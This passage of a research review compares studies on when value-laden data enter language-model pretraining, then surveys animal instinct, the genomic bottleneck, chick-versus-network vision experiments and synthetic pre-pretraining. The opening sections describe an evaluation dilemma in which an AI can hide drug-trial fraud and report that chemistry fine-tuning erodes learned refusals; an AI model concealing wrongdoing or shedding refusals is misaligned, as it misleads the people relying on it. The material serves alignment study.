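Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came closest to a fair comparison in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the model, and had another language model use it to comment on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment is a first-person reflection, 53 tokens long on average, inserted partway through the document after a marker for the assistant's voice. They annotated equal amounts of harmful and harmless text so that the voice would not appear only beside harmful material.

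One model trained on the reflections from the first token onwards, wherever their documents appeared. Another trained on them only in midtraining. To make both models train on exactly the same tokens, Minder and colleagues showed the second model all the annotated documents again at the end but calculated the loss only on the reflections, since it had already trained on the documents themselves. A third model had the reflections at both stages, so it trained on each one twice. All the models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections.

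The main test of values used moral dilemmas that the training never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone has fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and it can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the model with early reflections made the safer choice about 4 percentage points more often than the one with late reflections. With 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the gap was about 19 points. The gap on the harder questions about the constitution grew from about 7 points to 14.

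At the larger scale, late reflections did not improve scores on the dilemmas. The model with early reflections scored about 18 points higher than the model with none, and its lead over the model with late reflections was slightly larger. Models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice first, while all the others ranked learning and creativity first.

Resistance to harmful requests followed a different pattern. At both scales, the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better, and both did better than models without reflections. Minder and colleagues think recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals taught in post-training. The model with reflections at both stages did well on both values and refusals, so a developer does not have to choose between them.

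Two points at different scales make a weak trend, especially because both model size and the amount of text increased. The tests also measured which option the model assigned a higher probability to, rather than what it would write or do. Still, a 19-point gap with the same training tokens is the best evidence so far that the timing of value data matters.

But the "early" model was trained on reflections spread across all of pretraining, from start to finish, while the late model was trained on them in one concentrated stage. People often remember material better when they space out their study, and something similar could happen here. The early reflections were also mixed in with the documents the model was learning from, as Aydin and colleagues recommend. The result fits model raising well, but it gives no reason to think that the first part of training is special.

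### Why the results differ

The results are more consistent for refusals than for choices. Models in the first study often did best when safety data began after 20% or 60% of training, and in the third study late reflections were enough. Refusing a harmful request may be a fairly simple habit that a model can learn at any stage, provided it already understands the request. The habit is also easy to lose. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on chemistry lessons, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether the reflections had come early or late.

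The real conflict is over whether late training changes a model's choices between good and bad actions. Tice and colleagues found that late documents changed these choices greatly, while Minder and colleagues found that late reflections did not change them. Scale cannot explain the difference. Minder and colleagues found that the gap between early and late training grew with scale, but the models Tice and colleagues used were more than twice as large.

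The data probably explain much of the difference. For each of 2,671 test questions, Tice and colleagues generated nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI behaved well in a similar situation. The effect carried over to 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents, but those questions concerned the same kinds of risk. The reflections, by contrast, commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalize from them to the case of an AI reporting a drug trial.

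Another result from Tice and colleagues supports this explanation. They also added fiction in midtraining, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories improved the models' choices much less than the targeted documents did. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in situations the data describe, while broader values may need more time or a wider range of contexts. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing the effects of the same fiction added early and late in training.

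The learning rate could matter too, as it did with blurred images. Tice and colleagues lowered the rate to 4% of its peak by the end of pretraining, then raised it to 75% of the peak at the start of each late stage before lowering it again. Minder and colleagues put the late reflections in the cooldown, when engineers usually reduce the rate. If many of those reflections arrived when the updates were already small, some of the 19-point gap comes from the learning-rate schedule. Training a second late model at a higher rate could show how much.

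The two studies also differed in post-training. Minder and colleagues used conversations that matched the voice of the reflections. When they used ordinary answers instead, the early model lost its particular advantage on the dilemmas. They call the link between the assistant and the earlier voice "persona binding". Tice and colleagues used standard conversations whose safety examples mostly dealt with people misusing a model, so nothing in them reinforced the lessons about an AI's own conduct. Early values may be present in a model without affecting how it behaves as an assistant, much as traces of a lost first language don't enable a person to hold a conversation in it.

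### What would count as imprinting

To test whether models imprint on early values, an experimenter needs to equalize exposure, as in the third experiment, or the model that started earlier may simply have learned more. The test also needs a model whose value data stop early. An experimenter could train different models on the same reflections in the first, fifth or last tenth of pretraining, at the same density and learning rate, and use ordinary text for the rest. If the first model kept its values better than the one trained on them halfway through, the beginning of training would be special. If the last model did best, the pattern would be ordinary forgetting. The experimenter should also try a larger late dose, because if the model given that dose catches up with the first, the window is a sensitive period rather than a critical one.

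The hardest requirement is that values persist under later training that pushes against them. The chemistry lessons did not test this, since they were unrelated to the model's values. Values weakened in every model, and although they remained stronger in the models that had learned them early, those models had also started with stronger values. One safety example for every twenty chemistry lessons largely restored the values in all the models. This is useful to developers, but it also means that forgetting under unrelated training was easy to reverse regardless of when the models had first learned the values.

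A stricter test would train each model on reflections that argue for opposing values and count how many it takes to change the model's choices. The models should start this contrary training with similar scores, since a higher-scoring model's score would have to drop more before its choices changed. If early values are like a chick's first attachment, the model trained on them earliest should need the most contrary data. The chick experiments also suggest a way to test whether values that seem to have gone can return. After the contrary training, the experimenter could continue training on neutral text, the nearest equivalent of the chicks' three days alone, and see whether the model's choices drift back towards the values it learned first.

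## Innate behaviour and the limited capacity of the genome

The chicks received the same training with blue and green objects but stayed attached only to the blue one. Many mid-twentieth-century psychologists assumed that an animal could learn to connect any signal with any consequence about equally well, which would make a rat pressing a lever a fair model of learning in general. In the 1960s, results from laboratory rats and from animals trained for shows contradicted this assumption.

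### What animals learn easily

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at each lick. They made some rats ill and gave others an electric shock, then tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

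All the rats had experienced the flavour, the light and the noise together. The sick rats learned to avoid the flavour, so it was noticeable enough, and the shocked rats learned from the shock, so it was unpleasant enough. Yet the shocked rats did not connect the flavour with the shock. In a rat's ordinary life, bad food causes illness far more often than sudden pain in the feet.

In 1970, Martin Seligman called this unevenness "preparedness" and defined it by how little experience an animal needs before it reliably shows that it has learned a particular lesson. A rat is prepared to link taste with illness, unprepared to link a lever with food, which takes more trials, and "contraprepared" to link taste with shock. An experimenter can apply this definition to any learner, including a network, by counting examples. But the count alone can't show whether preparedness comes from an innate prior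 or from earlier learning, since an adult rat has already been eating for weeks.

The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland ran a company that had conditioned more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for zoos, shops and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they describe animals that mastered a task and then got worse at it, although the reward was still available.

One task required a pig to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. The pigs learned quickly and at first worked eagerly. But over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins repeatedly on the way, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and earned too little food to live on. The problem worsened when the animals were hungrier.

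A raccoon learned to pick up one coin and put it in a metal box, though it had trouble letting go. When it had to deposit two, it rubbed them together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing increased even though rubbing never earned food. Raccoons handle crayfish in much the same way. Breland and Breland used the term "instinctive drift" for trained behaviour giving way to an animal's instinctive ways of getting food, such as rooting in pigs.

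These are a trainer's case notes rather than controlled experiments, and they rarely include numbers. Where they do, not every animal drifted. In one exhibit, chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about 20% of them dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor. These chickens had pecked properly while the capsules lay still, and almost always began grabbing them only once the capsules came rolling down the slide.

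Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought that such behaviour looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal that regularly comes before food starts to produce feeding behaviour by itself, whether or not that behaviour is rewarded. On this account, the pig had learned that coins lead to food, so it began to treat them as food. That would explain why hunger made the drift worse and why it took weeks to appear. It also means that drift is partly learned, with instinct supplying the form of the behaviour.

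Designers of reward shaping usually worry about failures like that of the simulated cyclist, which collected as much reward as it could by riding in circles. The pig's failure was different, because its behaviour lost it food. A trainer who checked only whether the pig's rewards were correct would not have found the problem.

### Zador's case for innate wiring

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour depends on brain wiring that evolution has specified, and that this wiring also lets animals learn so fast.

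Zador starts from the number of labelled examples that networks of the time needed. One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million. To get as many answers, a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months without sleeping, so children must rely on something else. They might have a powerful way of learning from their plentiful unlabelled experience. Zador doesn't rule this out, but he points out that many animals are competent too early for such learning to explain everything. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea.

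Evolution favours innate behaviour because it helps animals survive while they are young. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

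In many of his examples, instinct and learning work together. Rats have "place cells", neurons that each become active in a particular spot. A map of these cells appears the first time a young rat explores outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. But the rat needs a new map for each new place. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to recognise individuals.

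Early competence is not conclusive evidence of innate wiring, because an animal predisposed to learn something can do so in very few trials, and waves of activity in the retina help to organise the visual system before the eyes open. The best evidence comes from experiments that controlled what animals experienced, such as those with the monkeys, or with mice that were raised by foster parents of another species and still dug their own species' burrows. These experiments show that some complex behaviour is innate, but not that most of it is, and Zador offers no way to estimate the proportion. His contrast between animals and networks trained on labelled data is also dated, because language models do most of their learning in pretraining, which needs no labels.

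### What fits in a genome

If evolution specifies the wiring, the instructions have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

$$3.2\times10^{9}\times 2 = 6.4\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 0.8\ \text{gigabytes}$$

The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons and at least $10^{14}$ connections. To list a connection, one has to name the neuron it leads to, and picking one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits. The full list therefore needs

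$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}\approx 460{,}000\ \text{gigabytes}$$

This is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador describes the shortfall as "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his figures give. He calls the mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

The ratio depends on the assumptions. *Lost in translation* cites a more conservative estimate of one bit per connection, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 17,000. But both calculations understate the gap by treating every base pair as useful and devoted to the brain, when the genome also has to build the rest of the body. No reasonable assumptions close the gap for humans, but it doesn't exist for a small enough animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection has about 91,000 entries. As Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) note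 in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. It could store the whole table about 2,000 times, and the wiring is much the same from one worm to the next.

A human genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of them. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the wiring is innate. Suppose that all $10^{11}$ neurons formed a grid in which each one connected to its four nearest neighbours. Every connection would be innate, because the rule fits in one sentence, even though the list of connections would be about 2,300 times too long for the genome. Now suppose that the neurons connected at random. The list would be just as long, but no short rule would reproduce it, and none of the particular connections would be inherited.

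Whether a genome can specify a brain's wiring depends on the length of the shortest description of that wiring. A genome of $n$ bits can distinguish at most $2^n$ wirings, so it cannot specify almost any of the conceivable wirings of a human brain, but it may still be able to specify a regular one. Nobody knows how short a description the real wiring has. The figure of 580,000 therefore doesn't measure how much of the brain is innate, or imply that all but one part in 580,000 comes from experience. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, but for the same reason, this conclusion needs evidence that the architecture is irregular as well as large.

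The genome's limited capacity isn't evidence for instinct over learning either. One of Zador's own examples of a compact rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule is very short because it leaves finding the network to a search. A genome that encoded only a good learning rule would fit easily through the bottleneck. Zador's case for innate behaviour has to rest on what young animals can do, since the bottleneck only constrains how evolution could have encoded that behaviour.

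Biologists have long studied the rules by which the genome guides development. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) takes the need for compression as a sign that brain development is orderly and does not work from a look-up table. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a network of genes, with weights that represent how strongly the genes switch one another on and off. In this analogy, evolution adjusts the weights, which shape the body and brain indirectly. The paper argues that this indirect encoding is more robust than a direct description of the animal and easier for evolution to modify.

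### Networks that generate networks

Rules such as "connect to your neighbours" can produce an orderly sheet of tissue, but a spider's web-building seems to need more specific instructions. Engineers have tested how much skill a short description can encode.

In 2019 Adam Gaier and David Ha looked for networks that would work with hardly any information in their weights. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tried several values for it, and searched for wiring diagrams that did well whatever the value. Some of these "weight-agnostic" networks could balance a pole on a simulated cart or make a two-legged figure walk, and others recognised handwritten digits far better than chance. The networks' ability had to come from their wiring, although finding that wiring took a long search.

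Shuvaev and colleagues kept the wiring diagram fixed and compressed the weights. They used a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a large one that performs the task. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecular tags that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight between them, and running it on every pair produces the whole large network. With ten-digit labels, a single rule such as "strong if the first digits match, weak if they don't" could determine as many as a million weights.

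They wanted a small network $G$ that minimises

$$J=E_0(G)+\gamma H(G)$$

Here $E_0$ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, $H$ is the amount of information in the small network, and $\gamma$ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice, they fixed the small network's size and minimized the error. They trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, replaced the large network's weights with this imperfect copy, and repeated the cycle. Over many rounds, the large network converged to weights that performed the task and could be generated by a simple rule.

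| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | about 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | about 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets about 10% on either task. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell back to 10%, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their typical size. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that inheriting a good range of starting values is useful in itself.

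The large network is "untrained" only in the sense that a newborn animal is, because its small network already encoded the results of many rounds of training on the same task. All of that training used gradient descent, which Shuvaev and colleagues do not offer as a realistic model of evolution. The experiment shows that a short description can hold a specific skill, but not that natural selection could find that description. A thousandfold compression is also far less than 580,000-fold.

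Zador had also hoped that the bottleneck would help an animal learn things its ancestors never met, because it might let through only the most general features. The results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the generated networks started far ahead but then improved no faster than an ordinary network would from the same accuracy. A network generated for digits learned to recognise items of clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

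Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better, but only for some layers. Networks whose first two layers came from the small network learned faster than networks with the same two layers copied directly from a CIFAR-10 network. This is the best evidence for the idea, because both versions had the same source and only one had passed through the bottleneck. When the small network generated the last two layers instead, learning was slower than from random weights. Early layers detect edges, which are useful for most pictures, while late layers are tied to particular categories, so compression may help only in layers whose features are general.

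Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the method to memory. Their network takes a string of ones and zeros and has to compute, for instance, whether the last $n$ digits contained an odd number of ones. It starts with one module of 20 to 80 units that solves the problem for two digits. The program then adds a copy of the module for each further digit and keeps the copy's internal connections fixed. Only the links between modules and the final outputs still have to be learned. The experimenters trained the links directly in one version and used a small network to generate them in the other.

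With direct training, each new module of 80 units adds 6,400 links to learn. The small network stayed almost the same size however many modules it had to connect, and the networks it produced solved equally hard problems. In these networks, the links into one module resembled those into another, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training.

When Hamidi and colleagues added random noise to the links, the generated networks held up better in the smaller sizes. However, they used noise of the same absolute size for both kinds of network, even though the links differed in size between the two. Noise of a given size does less damage to large links, so part of the advantage may have nothing to do with compression. Some of the small networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values. Since the small network learned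 during the task itself, the study is more about economical description than ability at birth.

### Chicks and networks in the same room

The claim that animals need innate knowledge because they learn from so little data is hard to test when animals and networks have such different experiences. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University has tried to match these experiences.

In Wood's original experiment, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in white chambers. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen, and they imprinted on it. In the second week, they could approach either this object or an unfamiliar one. They recognised their own from 11 new ranges of viewpoint, even where the new angle changed the image more than swapping the object would have.

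In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual animal around it and trained networks on what its camera recorded. The networks received no labels at this stage. Networks trained with five methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on new views, where guessing would give 50%. They also compared networks before and after training.

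| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional, 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 4-layer network learned by treating images close together in time as similar, and the other two learned from altered copies of single images. A convolutional network has a kind of innate prior, since its design assumes that the same small pattern can appear anywhere in an image. With enough layers, that assumption let an untrained network score 26 percentage points above chance. The smallest network started close to chance and still learned the task, so a strong prior was helpful but not essential.

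Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, had already gone further by testing vision transformers, which assume much less about space and are reputed to need enormous datasets. Trained on the same kind of images, transformers of every size did as well as the chicks or better, although the smallest scored lower than the rest. The convolutional networks scored about seven points higher than the transformers.

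These results undermine one version of the claim about data, that a chick with one object to look at has almost nothing to learn from. The chick sees that object from a new position every time it moves. If its visual system takes in ten images a second and it sleeps half the time, it gets about 430,000 images in its first day and three million in a week. The networks trained on at most 80,000, equivalent to roughly four hours of a chick's life. Networks trained only on images from the white room did about as well on the same test as networks trained on video from cameras worn by adults going about their day, so the lack of other objects was not much of a handicap.

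This count understates the networks' exposure, however. The 2023 transformers went through their 80,000 images 100 times, or eight million presentations, well over twice the chick's weekly total. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to compare the two and say they matched the environment, not the number of images.

The test also gave the networks an advantage over the chicks. To read out the networks' answers, the experimenters trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint. The chicks had no labels and had not studied the unfamiliar object beforehand. The networks still scored well above chance when the classifier was trained on only one range. In a version without labels, most of the networks reconstructed the familiar object more accurately than the new one. This version is much weaker evidence that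 the networks match the chicks, because the difference for the convolutional network, though statistically very clear, was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

A larger difference is that the chick controlled its own behaviour. Within days of hatching, it walked, moved its head, chose what to look at and cared enough about the object to follow it. In the simulation, a program supplied the movements and the network learned passively from the recording. Zador's argument was mainly about abilities like the chick's. The experiments show that one visual skill can be learned from a newborn's experience, provided that something already moves the newborn in a useful way.

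*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) shows how much the movement matters. Newborn chicks group objects by shape, even after growing up with a single object. Untrained transformers grouped objects by colour, but after training on a simulated chick's view of one rotating object, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. When the virtual animal stopped moving its head, or jumped from place to place instead of walking, most of the networks only partly learned to group by shape. None of them learned to do so when the experimenters shuffled the order of the images.

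Real chicks fail in a similar way. The 2024 study cites experiments in which chicks formed distorted impressions of an object when it moved too fast, and could not recognise it from new angles when it moved jerkily. Changing the same feature of the input harmed both learners, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar scores. Chicks' recognition also depends on what the object looks like. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them.

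Convolutional networks learned to group by shape in nearly all the restricted conditions and failed only when the images were shuffled. Their built-in assumption about space made up for the missing variety of views, roughly as an innate prior would for an animal with limited early experience.

Even the transformers had some built-in help. During training, the software randomly altered the colours of most images and turned some of them grey, which in effect supplied the assumption that colour is unreliable. In tests on video from human adults, transformers trained without either of these changes still grouped objects by colour. Pandey and colleagues reply that an eye can have the same effect. When they passed the video through a simulated human retina, which sees colour only near the centre of the gaze, the larger networks learned shape without the artificial changes. But the layout of the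 retina also evolved, so this moves the innate contribution from the brain to the eye. They also modelled the retina on a human's, not a chick's, and they claim only that their ingredients are sufficient for learning shape, not that animals learn it this way.

Some of what chicks know may persist despite contrary experience. Chicks remember objects that have moved out of sight, and they seem to need to see slow, smooth motion early in life to develop this ability. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports that the ability persists even when chicks see evidence against object permanence. A learner that simply fitted itself to what it saw should come to expect hidden objects to vanish if they always did. Training the same transformers in such a world would show whether they differ from chicks in this respect.

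## Starting biases in networks, and whether pretraining resembles evolution

The convolutional networks in the simulated chick chamber learned well partly because their designers built in an assumption about space. An engineer can give a network a starting bias through its architecture (the layout of its units and connections), its initial weights, or a short first stage of training on artificial data. Ordinary training doesn't change the architecture but can overwrite the weights, so a bias in the weights may not last.

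### What convolution assumes

Suppose the first layer of a network receives a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and checks every position for 64 different patterns. The layer then has 65,536 outputs. In a fully connected layer, each output has its own weight for every input:

$$3{,}072\times 65{,}536\approx 201\ \text{million weights}$$

A convolutional layer assumes that useful patterns are small, so each output depends only on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, or 27 numbers. That alone would cut the total to about 1.8 million weights. It also assumes that a pattern looks the same wherever it appears, so all 1,024 positions share one set of weights for each pattern:

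$$27\times 64 = 1{,}728\ \text{weights}$$

The fully connected layer has about 117,000 times as many weights as the convolutional layer. It could reach the same solution, but only by learning each pattern separately at every position, from photographs that show the pattern there. The convolutional layer has to treat all positions alike, which helps if position doesn't matter. If position does matter, more data will not correct the layer.

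### A prior in the starting weights

Initial weights impose a weaker bias, because training can change them. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used initial weights to give a network the biases of a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any data arrive, and then combines that probability with how well the hypothesis fits the data. Each hypothesis was a formal language, a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with shorter definitions had higher prior probabilities.

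McCoy and Griffiths transferred the prior by meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. In each of 25,000 episodes, they drew a language from the prior and made a temporary copy of the network. They trained the copy on some strings from the language and tested it on others. Then they adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would do better after the same training. If the copy takes a single training step, the rule is

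$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original network's weights, $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{test}}$ are the losses on the two sets of strings, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the learning rates of the copy and the original.

A network with one weight shows how this differs from ordinary pretraining. Suppose a gentle task has the loss $\theta^2/2$, so its best weight is 0, and a steep task has the loss $9(\theta-10)^2/2$, so its best weight is 10. Pretraining on both together settles at 9, because errors on the steep task add more to the loss. One more step at a learning rate of 0.1 then takes the weight to 9.9 for the steep task but only to 8.1 for the gentle one. Meta-learning settles at 1, close to the gentle task's best weight, because that task takes longer to learn.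 From there, one step takes the weight to 9.1 for the steep task or 0.9 for the gentle one.

McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 formal languages. It needed only slightly more examples than the Bayesian model, while a network of the same design with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took up to a week to learn one language, and the network took at most five minutes.

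That speed made it practical to train the network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The network reached a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 from random starting weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model's predictions are spread across at each point, so lower is better. The bias made more difference with less text. In an earlier version of the paper, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report that a small network trained on 1/32 of the text scored 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it.

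To check that the prior was responsible, they removed one ingredient at a time from the practice languages. Networks that had practised without repetition did worse on formal languages that needed it and on English sentences with strings of nested phrases. They had expected another ingredient, which made two parts of a string match, to explain why their network was unusually good at predicting a repeated English sentence, but removing it made no difference. The method therefore controls the bias well within formal languages but gives much less control over its effects on English.

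In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues object that McCoy and Griffiths's network has no Bayesian prior at all, because a real prior influences the learner throughout training, whereas meta-learning only changes where learning starts. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the network fitted its training strings better but did worse on new ones.

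They also tested a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, the network correctly predicted where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples, the limit rose only to 45, while the Bayesian model had learned the rule for any length. The original test did not reveal this because it covered only the 25 most common strings, which are short.

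These results rule out a Bayesian prior in the strict sense. But the network still starts out able to learn some languages more easily than others, and getting from 16 to 38 takes more than memorisation. An animal's inherited wiring may also be a starting point that experience can overwrite, so the objection weakens the comparison with innate behaviour less than it weakens the claim about Bayesian learning.

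### Brackets and cellular automata before text

A simpler way to set the starting weights is to train a language model briefly on artificial data before training it on text, called pre-pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used strings of brackets. Every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket later in the string, but pairs could cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way reached the same loss on English after 1.1 billion tokens, including the brackets, as a model without pre-pretraining did after 1.63 billion.

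The benefit depended on the structure of the brackets. Random strings made later learning worse, and strings that copied the bracket data's short-range statistics but not its rule helped less than the brackets did. Too much practice also made later learning worse. Hu and colleagues also identified which attention heads, the parts of the model that draw information from earlier tokens, mattered most for brackets. After training on English, removing all the other heads did much less harm than removing the same number at random, so the model had evidently reused what it learned from brackets.

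In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on grids of cells that change over time before training them on text. A small random network sets the rule by which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The rule differs for every sequence, so the model has to infer it from the earlier grids. After 164 million tokens of this training, models with 400 million to 3 billion weights mostly had 4–6% lower perplexity on web text, mathematics and code. At the largest size, the advantage lasted through 98 billion tokens of text. The gain was much smaller on school mathematics problems, where the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

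Other artificial data also seem to work. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains in models with up to 1.3 billion weights when data from simple algorithms make up 0.1–0.3% of training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses formal proofs and finds changes in the model's internal representations that last through 100 billion tokens of text.

### Do the gains last?

Two larger studies from autumn 2026 reach opposite conclusions.

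| Study | Largest model | Most text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.6 billion tokens | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Lee, Han and colleagues | 3 billion | 98 billion | Perplexity about 6% lower |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | Benchmark scores about 1 point higher |
| Stern and colleagues | 881 million | 50 billion | No gain for the same computation |

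Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models on brackets and then on several mixtures of text. A model with 3 billion weights averaged 62.3 across ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of one mixture, while a model without the bracket training averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The average gain was smaller at 7 billion weights, at 0.6 points. Replacing the brackets with extra ordinary text made almost no difference to scores, so the benefit came from the brackets.

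They doubt that training on brackets teaches a model grammar. The models became reliably better at recognising grammatical sentences in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, though in all 12 they became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Brackets and cellular automata both require a model to look back to a particular earlier position. Training on deleting duplicate tokens, which only requires knowing whether a token has appeared before, lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points.

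Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced the cellular-automaton result and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the standard deviation of the random numbers that initially represent each token from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the cellular automata no longer helped. The earlier gain had depended on a poor choice of random starting weights.

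With better starting weights, brackets and cellular automata still helped when added to 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, more training on text was always at least as good as artificial data for predicting text, even if the model had to reread the same 100 million tokens. Rereading was probably only a small handicap, because their budget allowed about three passes through the text, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and they cite earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text. Artificial data might compare better if the model had already read the text dozens of times.

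The studies measured different things, which explains part of the conflict. Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text, while Yamaguchi and colleagues measured answers to questions and did not claim better prediction. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights, and they trained most of their models only once. They called a gain stable if it exceeded the variation between saved copies of the same run, but that variation is a poor guide to how another run would turn out. Repeating their experiment with several runs and better starting weights would show whether the benefit is real at 3 billion weights or more. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) adds to the need for caution because it found that the original bracket result did not hold consistently across languages and model sizes.

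Stern and colleagues also found that models lost their skill at the artificial tasks as soon as training on text began. They take this as a sign that the bias disappears too, but the evidence is weak. The speech networks that seemed to have forgotten German still relearned it faster, and Hu and colleagues found the bracket heads in use after training on English. Mixing the artificial data into the text throughout training preserved the skill but did not significantly improve text prediction.

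### Practising on noise

Random strings harmed the language models, but random noise may help image networks. An untrained network is often very confident in its answers, even though its weights are random. In *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, Cheon and Paik (2026) correct this by first training the network on images of random noise with random labels.

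When ten labels are equally common and unrelated to the images, a network minimizes its average loss by giving each label a probability of 10%. The loss is then $\ln 10$, or 2.30. A network that gives one label 91% and the others 1% each has an average loss of 4.15, so training pushes its confidence down to chance. According to an earlier version, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), the network's confidence then stays in line with its accuracy as it learns from real data, and is low for images unlike any it has seen.

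The same laboratory had used noise for another purpose in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport* (2024). Ordinary training sends errors back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, and brains have no known way to do this. An alternative method sends the errors back through separate random weights, and the network learned faster with it after first being trained on noise.

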